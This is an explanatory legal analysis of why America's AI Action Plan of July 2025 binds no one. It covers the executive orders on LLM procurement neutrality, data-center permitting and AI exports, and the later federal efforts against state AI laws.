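# The legal status of America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

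## What the plan is and why it does not bind anyone

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a 28-page strategy document on artificial intelligence, on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 recommendations to federal executive branch agencies, on subjects ranging from deregulation and data-center construction to export controls and biosecurity.

The plan is a set of recommendations written by three presidential advisers. Congress never passed it and the President never issued it as an order, so it places no obligations on federal agencies, companies, states or anyone else. Readers sometimes mistake it for law, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, could give that impression because it carries the label "Enacted" next to the date of publication. The binding texts issued on that date were three executive orders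 (written directives that the President signs), which Trump addressed to agencies. They covered data-center permitting, "woke AI" and AI exports.

### An order to write a plan

On January 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 2 makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 4 gives Trump's assistants for science and technology and for national security, along with his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, 180 days to "develop and submit to the President an action plan" for achieving that policy. They had to coordinate with other White House staff, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House office that instructs agencies on spending and procurement), and any agency heads considered relevant.

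Section 4 required the advisers to write a plan and submit it, but it did not require agencies to carry it out. In Section 5, where Trump wanted agencies to act, he wrote that they "shall". He ordered agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind measures under President Biden's 2023 AI order that conflicted with the new policy, or at least to propose doing so, and he gave OMB 60 days to rewrite two of its memoranda.

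The 180 days ran out on July 22, and the White House published the plan the next day. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed its introduction. Rubio was also Secretary of State, but he signed as Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs. Kratsios's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), led the drafting, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The drafters had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on.

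Dean Ball, who worked on the plan's text, published a post about it, *America's AI Action Plan*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional on release day. He described the plan as a catalogue of steps that the government "can take with existing funding and statutory authorities" over the next one to three years. By his account, the drafters included only steps they thought agencies already had the power to take. This helps explain how the plan could have effects without legal force.

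### What an entry looks like

The plan has thirty subsections, grouped under three "pillars". The first pillar, on innovation, has fifteen subsections, which cover deregulation, open models, worker training, research and the government's own use of AI. The second, on infrastructure, has eight, including ones on permitting, the electric grid and chip factories. The third, on diplomacy and security, has seven, which cover exports, export controls, testing models for national security risks, and biosecurity.

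Each subsection makes an argument and then lists bullets under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". A typical bullet names a task and often a lead agency, but sets no deadline or penalty. One recommends that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. Another recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A third recommends that Commerce develop new export controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines.

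Other bullets recommend so little that it is hard to see how anyone could violate them. For example, NIST should "consider" turning a deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline, and a group of agencies should "explore" a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands.

### From statute to strategy document

Federal instruments differ in who can issue them and in whom they can bind.

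| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Anyone it covers, including companies and individuals | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 |
| Regulation | An agency, under power from a statute | Agencies and private parties, within the limits of that statute | Export controls on chipmaking machines |
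| Executive order | The President, under the Constitution or a statute | Federal officials and agencies; private parties mostly indirectly | Executive Order 14179 |
| Guidance | OMB or another agency | Agencies, where OMB instructs them; for others it is usually advice | The two OMB memoranda that Trump ordered rewritten |
| Strategy document | The White House or an agency | Nobody | The plan |

Everything below the first row gets its legal force from a statute or the Constitution. An agency cannot regulate companies merely because the President wants it to. Courts can set aside an agency's action under an executive order if the action conflicts with a statute, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. The primer also cites a 1957 House committee report, which found that executive orders generally govern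 officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly.

The bullet on chipmaking sub-systems illustrates the difference between the rows. A company that makes these parts had no new legal duty on July 24, 2025. It would have one if Commerce issued a regulation under an export-control statute. The plan would be part of that regulation's history, but the regulation's authority would come from the statute.

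A binding instruction to write a document does not make the document binding. In the National AI Initiative Act, Congress required NIST to create the AI Risk Management Framework, but using the framework is voluntary for everyone. In much the same way, Executive Order 14179 required officials to write the plan but did not make the plan binding.

### The test for legal force

No statute defines an executive order or gives the President a general power to issue one, though Richards notes that lawyers widely accept that the power exists. A particular directive has legal force only if its authority comes from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the President's own powers, or from a delegation by Congress.

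The classic case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a concurring opinion that courts now treat as the standard framework. It sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the President goes against Congress's will.

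The same requirement applies to documents with less formal titles. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a presidential memorandum meant to carry out an order of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that the memorandum had no legal effect because neither the Constitution nor Congress authorized it.

To bind anyone, a document must be a directive as well as rest on legal authority. The leading views on what counts as a directive come from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law. *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), written in response to a question from the White House counsel, concludes that a presidential directive carries no less weight than an executive order, because legal effect depends on the substance of the President's action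 rather than the document's title or form. It cites a 1945 Justice Department memorandum about an informal letter in which President Roosevelt stated the government's policy on certain strategic materials. The memorandum concluded that the letter was a presidential directive "having the force and effect of law".

Under that principle, a White House cover does not make the plan binding, and nobody can dismiss the plan just because that cover lacks the words "executive order".

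Nine years later the same office considered a document that looked far more like a command than the plan does. The Department of Justice's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009) concerns a memorandum from President Lyndon Johnson to the heads of departments and agencies. The memorandum states that "use of the polygraph is prohibited" in the executive branch, with three exceptions. Johnson apparently signed it in January 1967, and a division of the Justice Department had relied on it when giving advice. The office still concluded that it bound no one, because Johnson had never issued it as a directive and nobody at the time had understood it to have legal effect.

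The lawyers relied on archival evidence that the memorandum had never taken effect. It was missing from the White House's collection of presidential memoranda to agency heads. The chief clerk of the White House files had left a note with the surviving copy: "It was held up on instructions after signature." None of the agencies the lawyers consulted had a record of receiving it. In April 1968 the chairman of the Civil Service Commission was still listing a presidential directive as one option among several, and that June Johnson approved testimony that the executive branch had no final position on polygraphs. As a fallback, the lawyers argued that Johnson's later instructions would have revoked the memorandum even if it had once taken effect. Their main argument is the one that matters for the plan, because it means that a President's signature under mandatory language is not enough if the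 President never put the document into force as a command.

### The test applied to the plan

Neither opinion deals with the plan. The conclusion below is an inference from them, not a ruling by a court or the Office of Legal Counsel, though several lawyers and analysts reached the same conclusion at the time.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan as advisers to the President. In February 2025 the government had to explain to a federal court what powers Elon Musk held as a senior adviser to the President. In *Declaration of Joshua Fisher*, a sworn statement, Fisher (2025), the director of the White House's Office of Administration, said that Musk, like other senior White House advisers, had no authority to make government decisions himself and could "only advise the President and communicate the President's directives." The government had an interest in making Musk's role look small,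 so the statement deserves some caution as a description of how power works in practice, but it fits the formal authority of Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio well. Rubio could give orders to the State Department as its Secretary, but he did not sign in that capacity, and no Secretary of State can give orders to Commerce or Labor.

Fisher's second verb, *communicate*, allows for advisers to pass on a directive. If the plan passed on a command from Trump, its authors' own lack of authority would not matter. The wording suggests that it did not. America's AI Action Plan says its objective is to "articulate policy recommendations", and it heads each list "Recommended Policy Actions". The quotation from Trump at the front is about technological dominance and contains no instruction.

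Executive Order 14179 opens with "By the authority vested in me as President" and goes on to "it is hereby ordered". The plan contains neither phrase. Under the 2000 opinion, their absence does not by itself settle whether the plan is binding, since Roosevelt's letter was binding despite its informality. But it is good evidence that Trump did not intend the plan to bind agencies, especially because he signed three orders the day the plan came out. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by a research center at Georgetown University, describes those orders as putting some of the plan's recommendations into operation. Much of that work would have been unnecessary if the plan had already bound agencies.

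People at the time also understood the plan as nonbinding, and contemporary understanding weighed heavily in the polygraph case. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, called the plan "not a formally binding document" that requires nothing of agencies or private entities, and contrasted it with the three orders, which do bind agencies. CSET likewise described the key proposals as "just that — proposals". The White House used the words "strategy" and "blueprint" in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release from the following day. In January 2026 the staff of the House Science Committee, under a Republican majority friendly to the plan, still wrote of what it "recommends", "advises" and "suggests".

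### The case for reading it as binding

Some of the bullets sound like commands. One reads "Mandate that all Federal agencies ensure", as far as practicable, that employees who could benefit from advanced language models have access to them and training in their use. Another reads "Require federally funded researchers to disclose" certain datasets. A third would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids only from providers that screen orders and customers.

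But these verbs appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and the plan recommends that somebody issue a mandate or impose a requirement. The third bullet also calls for somebody to "create enforcement mechanisms", which nobody would need to recommend if the requirement were already in force. A university that read the plan on July 23 could not have learned from it what to do, by when, or who would check.

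One bullet calls on the government to meet an existing legal duty by issuing regulations on access to federal data. A 2018 statute, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, requires OMB to write those regulations, and would still require it to do so if the White House withdrew the plan.

Trump's involvement is a better argument that the plan is binding, but it falls short because he did not state the policy himself. He commissioned the plan, his White House published it under his name and title, and Rubio said in the White House (2025) announcement that its goals "set expectations for the Federal Government". A letter from Roosevelt stating a policy could have the force of law, but Roosevelt wrote as President and stated the government's policy himself, whereas Trump received advice, in a document described in its own text as advice, and let his staff publish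 it.

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, a one-sentence note signed by the President, telling agency heads to carry out every action the plan recommends, would have been a presidential directive. Neither the plan nor Executive Order 14179 contains such an instruction. Such a directive would still have applied only to agencies, and only within their statutory powers.

The plan does carry considerable political weight. Department heads answer to the President, who can dismiss them, and OSTP oversees the plan's implementation, according to the House Science Committee. A Secretary of Labor who ignored the bullets addressed to that department would break no law but might well lose the job. The drafters kept mostly to existing powers, so a willing agency head could often begin at once. Many of the bullets need no new statute, and what an agency does to carry them out can bind people.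 The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*, a think tank analysis that counts 103 actions, judges the plan's steps to protect AI innovation "unenforceable without congressional action", but that would go too far as a verdict on the whole plan.

But the agency has to find those powers outside the plan. For example, the plan recommends that agencies with discretionary AI funding limit money to states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective, but only "consistent with applicable law". In Trump's first term, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on his order to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. In Richards's account, the judges reasoned that the Constitution gives the power to spend to Congress, and that Congress had not let the President attach this condition to new grants. That condition came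 from a signed executive order, so an agency that cut off a state's grant and could cite only a recommendation from three advisers would be in an even weaker position.

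## What the three executive orders of July 23, 2025 require

On three of the plan's subjects, agencies had orders as well as recommendations. Trump's three executive orders of July 23 state what officials "shall" do and, in several places, set a deadline.

### Order 14319: the language models that agencies buy

The plan recommends updating federal procurement guidelines so that the government contracts only with frontier language model developers who keep their systems objective and free from top-down ideological bias. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), makes a similar rule mandatory. Under Section 3, agency heads "shall" buy only large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

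The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

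That exception makes the neutrality principle looser than the order's title suggests. Vendors can meet their duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), specifications or evaluations. Under this wording, an agency could probably buy a deliberately slanted model if the vendor disclosed the slant.

Section 4 gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to issue guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued it three weeks late, on December 11, as the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought 2025). From that date, any solicitation or order for an LLM had to include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies "should,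 to the extent practicable," also add the terms to contracts already in force, and do so before using any option to extend them.

The memorandum does not cover AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. It also exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them. For models under a free, open-source license, agencies need only set up procedures for checking them before use.

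Most of the memorandum concerns documentation. An agency must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a developer's summary of how it built and tested the product), user resources such as tutorials, and a way to submit complaints. Depending on how the agency plans to use the model, it may also ask about system prompts, bias tests, training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign regulations.

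Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it bars no particular LLM and only requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified their models. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts escape close scrutiny. The text supports both criticisms, since the bias evaluations that an agency may request are ones the vendor ran, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" allows wide discretion. But Vought told agencies to make the terms material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

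The order requires agencies to include a term in new LLM contracts that makes the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. Vought's memorandum does not mention this harsher remedy. Two agencies have since handled the requirement differently.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, came out on May 8, 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline for updated policies. It contains a ready-made contract clause. A vendor that breaks the clause receives written notice and time to correct the problem at its own expense. If the vendor does not correct it, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate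 the contract. The clause does not address decommissioning costs. For now, the letter excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, took longer and ended up with softer wording on bias. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares its first two drafts. In March 2026, GSA proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles. In June, it proposed that they "ensure" compliance. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies then objected to parts of the draft, including the unbiased AI terms, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry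 concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

GSA's final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. It also kept the provision on decommissioning costs, but capped a contractor's liability at 25% of the affected order.

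GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulation before formal rulemaking. It planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts agencies use to order goods and services, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

Neither clause probably does everything Trump ordered. The Energy Department's clause has no decommissioning term. GSA's clause makes vendors pay only part of the decommissioning costs when those costs are large, and it requires vendors only to make an effort to comply, although the order requires compliance. The order requires these terms only "to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law", which an agency might cite in its defense, but neither the OMB memorandum nor the Energy Department's letter identifies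 a law that prevents agencies from including them.

Order 14319 binds a vendor only through a contract containing one of these clauses, so a vendor can avoid the duties by not selling to the government. If a developer sells the same model to the Energy Department and to a hospital chain, the clause covers only the department's purchase. The order states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A developer might still choose to change a model for all its customers because a separate government version would cost too much to maintain.

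### Order 14318: permits and land for data centers

The plan recommends creating new exclusions from environmental review for data centers, expanding the use of a fast-track permitting process, considering a nationwide water permit, and opening federal land to construction. Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), assigns all four tasks to named officials.

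Its benefits go to "Qualifying Projects". A project must first be either a data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for AI work, or infrastructure or a factory for the things data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines, chips and network switches. It then qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce;
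- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The second condition repeats the threshold in the definition of a data center project, so practically every data center that meets the definition qualifies automatically. The other three conditions matter mainly for suppliers. For example, a turbine factory that draws 20 megawatts could qualify under the $500 million condition or by designation.

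The order mixes duties with permissions, and some of the duties leave the official to decide whether anything happens.

| Subject | Who acts | "Shall" or "may" | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial support for qualifying projects | Commerce | Shall launch an initiative, which "could include" loans, grants and tax incentives | None |
| Existing environmental exclusions | Each relevant agency | Shall identify useful ones | 10 days |
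| New environmental exclusions | Council on Environmental Quality | Shall coordinate with agencies on them | None |
| Listing as a fast-track "transparency project" | Head of the federal permitting council | May designate | 30 days after an agency identifies the project |
| Air, water and toxic-substance rules | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Shall help speed up permits by developing or modifying regulations | None |
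| Reuse of polluted sites | EPA | Shall identify sites and write guidance | 180 days for the guidance |
| Nationwide water permits | Army | Shall review whether data centers need their own | 180 days |
| Sites on federal land | Interior and Energy | Shall offer authorizations for sites they identify | None |
| Military land | Defense | Shall lease available land, when the Secretary finds it "necessary or desirable" | None |

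The environmental provisions rely on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions before taking them. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, so each project of that type doesn't need a detailed study. The order gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that other agencies could adopt. It sets no deadline for creating new ones, which takes more work.

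Section 5 is also meant to keep some federally funded projects out of environmental review altogether. The statute exempts certain kinds of financial aid when the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses it. Trump directed agencies to presume that they lack such control if federal money covers less than half of a project's cost. The 50 percent figure comes from the order, and a judge deciding whether a loan counts as a major federal action would start from the statute.

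The fast-track process comes from a 2015 statute called FAST-41. The head of the permitting council may list a qualifying project as a transparency project and publish its review schedule on a public dashboard, but "shall" speed up the move of eligible projects to full "covered" status. For projects that don't meet the usual criteria for that status, the council "may consider" other ways for them to qualify.

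The Army had until January 19, 2026 to review the nationwide permits that allow certain kinds of construction in rivers and wetlands. It had to determine whether a permit specific to data centers "is needed", so it could have complied in full by deciding that it was not. The plan similarly recommended only that the government explore the need for such a permit.

Once Interior and Energy identify sites, agencies must also start Endangered Species Act consultations that cover ten years of common construction work, instead of consulting on each project separately. The order does not require a public progress report on any of these tasks.

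### Order 14320: the exports program

The plan recommends a Commerce Department program that would collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" AI export packages and help the selected groups make deals abroad. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gave Commerce 90 days, until October 21, 2025, to "establish and implement" the program as the American AI Exports Program. Commerce also had to issue a public call for proposals and close it within 90 days, but the order sets no date for issuing the call.

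Each proposal must cover five layers: hardware, with its storage, cloud services and networking; data pipelines and labeling; AI models; security measures; and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. The companies must also name target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help they want, and comply with export controls. Packages that Commerce selects get priority access to federal financing tools. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates these tools. The order relies on loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance that existing statutes authorize, and it provides no new money.

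Commerce described how it would review the packages in a notice of April 10, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026), selected groups may get help with advocacy, export-license reviews and financing referrals if officials decide this serves American interests, but selection does not guarantee financing or any other benefit. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the program had drawn 78 applications by mid-July, which a Commerce official said was three times what the department had expected.

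Commerce named the first 33 packages on November 16, 2026. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American commercial diplomats offer foreign buyers a "menu" of packages, and the chosen packages get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for financing. Salesforce's package, for example, combines the company's cloud architecture with data management from Informatica and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies.

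A second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. That goes beyond the order's call for proposals, which requires every proposal to include all five layers. Commerce may well be able to support single deals under its ordinary export-promotion powers, but such deals don't fit the order's definition of a priority package.

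Commerce has set up the program and selected packages, as Trump ordered. It is much less clear whether this increases exports. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June that the administration should use the program as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Selecting 33 packages does not show that the program led to new deals, because large companies were already selling AI abroad. Better evidence would be deals that would have failed without a federal loan or a faster license.

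### Limits that all three orders share

Each order ends with nearly the same general provisions, under which agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". For example, EPA can rewrite a Clean Air Act rule to speed up permits, but only within the limits of that act.

The requirement that Congress fund any spending matters most for the financial support in Order 14318. The Commerce Department can look for loans and grants that Congress has already funded, but neither it nor the President can spend money that Congress has not provided or create a new tax credit by order.

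The general provisions also state that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. A data-center developer could not sue the Army for missing the 180-day deadline, a company in one of the 33 export groups could not demand a loan by citing Order 14320, and a rival vendor could not sue over a GSA clause it thinks is too soft. Enforcing the orders is up to the President and the people who work for him.

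Any President can also revoke these orders. President Trump used one sentence in Section 4 of Order 14318 to revoke Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which President Biden had signed about six months earlier, on January 14, 2025. Congress had no part in the revocation, and no agency had to hold a comment period first.

Revoking an order would not undo everything that agencies had done under it. A signed contract keeps its neutrality clause until the parties change it, and an agency generally needs a new rulemaking to repeal a regulation it has issued. The Energy Department's letter stays in effect until the department replaces or cancels it. Vought's memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, even if Order 14319 is still in force.

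### How courts can review what agencies do

Despite the clause about enforceable rights, people can still sue an agency over what it does to carry out an order. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually lets people harmed by a final agency action challenge it in court. A judge can set the action aside if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory powers, or skips a required procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the act, so challengers usually target the agency's action rather than the order behind it.

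If the Army issued a nationwide permit for data centers, an environmental group could argue that the permit violates the Clean Water Act, which allows such general permits only for activities with minimal adverse effects. The Army would have to defend the permit with evidence about rivers and wetlands, and the President's request for a review would not help its case.

Courts apply the same check to orders about purchasing. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers, and the Labor Department issued regulations to carry out the order. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington struck the policy down. Federal labor law left employers free to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the government could not use its buying power to take that freedom away. To win a similar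 case about Order 14319, a vendor would have to show that the AI terms violate a statute or a constitutional right.

A vendor that loses a contract over those terms can also challenge the contracting officer's decision under the Contract Disputes Act, either by appealing to a board of contract appeals or by suing in the Court of Federal Claims. The judges would look first at the clause the vendor signed, so the government could lose a case under the final wording ("reasonable efforts") that it might have won under GSA's June wording ("ensure").

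## How other recommendations became binding, or did not

The July orders covered only a few of the plan's subjects. Legal force matters when a recommendation depends on people who don't want to cooperate, but agencies could carry out many of the remaining recommendations without new legal authority, because they can already hold meetings, commission studies and ask for public comments.

### Five routes to legal force

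The quickest way to make a recommendation binding is another executive order, which can bind agencies as soon as the President signs it. For example, the plan recommended better scientific datasets and more use of AI in research. Trump later signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which combines federal datasets with supercomputers to speed up science. Kratsios presented it as part of carrying out the plan in testimony to the House Science Committee on January 14, 2026.

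A regulation usually takes longer, but it can bind companies. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons for its final rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of these steps, so Commerce could impose the plan's recommended controls on chipmaking subsystems with little warning.

An agency can also attach conditions to its grants if Congress has given it that power. Suppose the National Institutes of Health wrote the plan's DNA screening requirement into its grant terms. A university that accepted the money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen their customers, while a private laboratory without federal funding could keep buying from anyone. Contract terms, such as GSA's AI clause, bind vendors in much the same way.

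A statute can bind almost anyone, but it is the hardest of the five to obtain. The House Science Committee held its January hearing partly to prepare legislation to renew the National AI Initiative Act.

### State AI laws: what the plan recommended

In the summer of 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that a group of Republican senators had proposed in a budget bill (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The plan, released a few weeks later, took a milder approach. It advised limiting AI grants to some states and recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work.

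The same passage includes a disclaimer that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan does not define "prudent", but a definition was unnecessary because no state law changed on July 23 and no agency had to act.

### Order 14365 and its seven tasks

Trump went much further on December 11, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and gave officials seven tasks. The last column of the table shows what would have to happen before each task could displace a state law.

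| Task | Who acts | Deadline | What could displace a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | A court ruling |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce | March 11, 2026 | Nothing in the list itself |
| Make listed states ineligible for certain broadband money | Commerce | March 11, 2026 | Nothing, since a state could keep its law and lose the money |
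| Determine whether other grants may carry similar conditions | All agencies | None | Nothing, though a state might agree not to enforce its law |
| Start a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | FCC chairman | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | A valid FCC regulation |
| Explain when the Federal Trade Commission Act overrides state laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman | March 11, 2026 | A court ruling that accepts the explanation |
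| Recommend legislation | Two presidential advisers | None | A statute |

The order does not mention the plan, which had not recommended suing any state. Trump relied on his own authority as President. The grant provision comes closest to the plan's advice, but it only requires agencies to "determine whether" they may impose conditions.

None of these tasks could void a state law by itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, to federal statutes and treaties, and to regulations that agencies validly issue under a statute. A policy that the President declares in an order to his own officials is not one of these, so a state law can contradict Order 14365 and remain in force. The order's text is consistent with this, because in it Trump asked for legislation to preempt state laws, which would have been unnecessary if the order already preempted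 them.

### The lawsuits

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the only state law that Trump singled out in the order (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The act placed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it on April 9, 2026.

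The Justice Department joined the case later that month. It objected that the act would force models to produce false results, and that the act exempted discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress past discrimination. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first time since Order 14365 that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for a preliminary injunction, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The agreement covered only xAI, and the act remained law for everyone else. Colorado replaced the act on May 14, before any court had ruled, when Governor Jared Polis signed a law built around notice requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*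 (2026). The federal suit may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but efforts to amend and delay the act were already under way when xAI sued.

In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This time it filed a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's view without making the government a party. Order 14365's exemption for child safety laws applies only to the legislation that Trump's advisers were to recommend, so the department remained free to oppose such laws in court.

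The task force may have trouble winning with some of the arguments the order suggests, such as the claim that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that kind of challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though most of the farms affected were in other states.

### The FTC's theory of preemption

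The FTC missed its March deadline, and on July 1, 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and under the proposal the commission would apply that ban to AI companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones (Arnold & Porter, 2026). If a state law required such a distortion, a company could not obey both the state and the FTC, and the federal statute would prevail.

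Real conflicts of this kind override state laws, but there is disagreement over whether the FTC can establish one by announcing it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the commission cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

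A Supreme Court case supports the critics. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared in the preamble to a regulation that its approval of drug labels overrode certain state lawsuits. The Court gave the declaration no weight, partly because the agency had never invited comments on it. The FTC has at least asked for comments on its statement. But a judge would still have to find that the statute conflicts with a particular state law, and by the time the commission voted, Colorado had already replaced the law that best fits the FTC's theory. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

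### The broadband money

The funding condition in Order 14365 applies to part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. According to S&P Global, roughly half of the fund is going to construction. The condition applies to the other half, about $21 billion in "non-deployment" money that states hope to use for other purposes.

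The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the program, was due to issue the conditions by March 11, 2026. It postponed them five days before the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Arielle Roth, promised a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance would come "this summer". Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that six senators from both parties were still pressing for it at the end of September.

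The condition also depends on Commerce's list of onerous laws, which the department had not published by about May 2026, according to a Jenner & Block newsletter. Without the list, states cannot know whether their AI laws would cost them money. The delay has also held up funds for states regardless of their AI laws.

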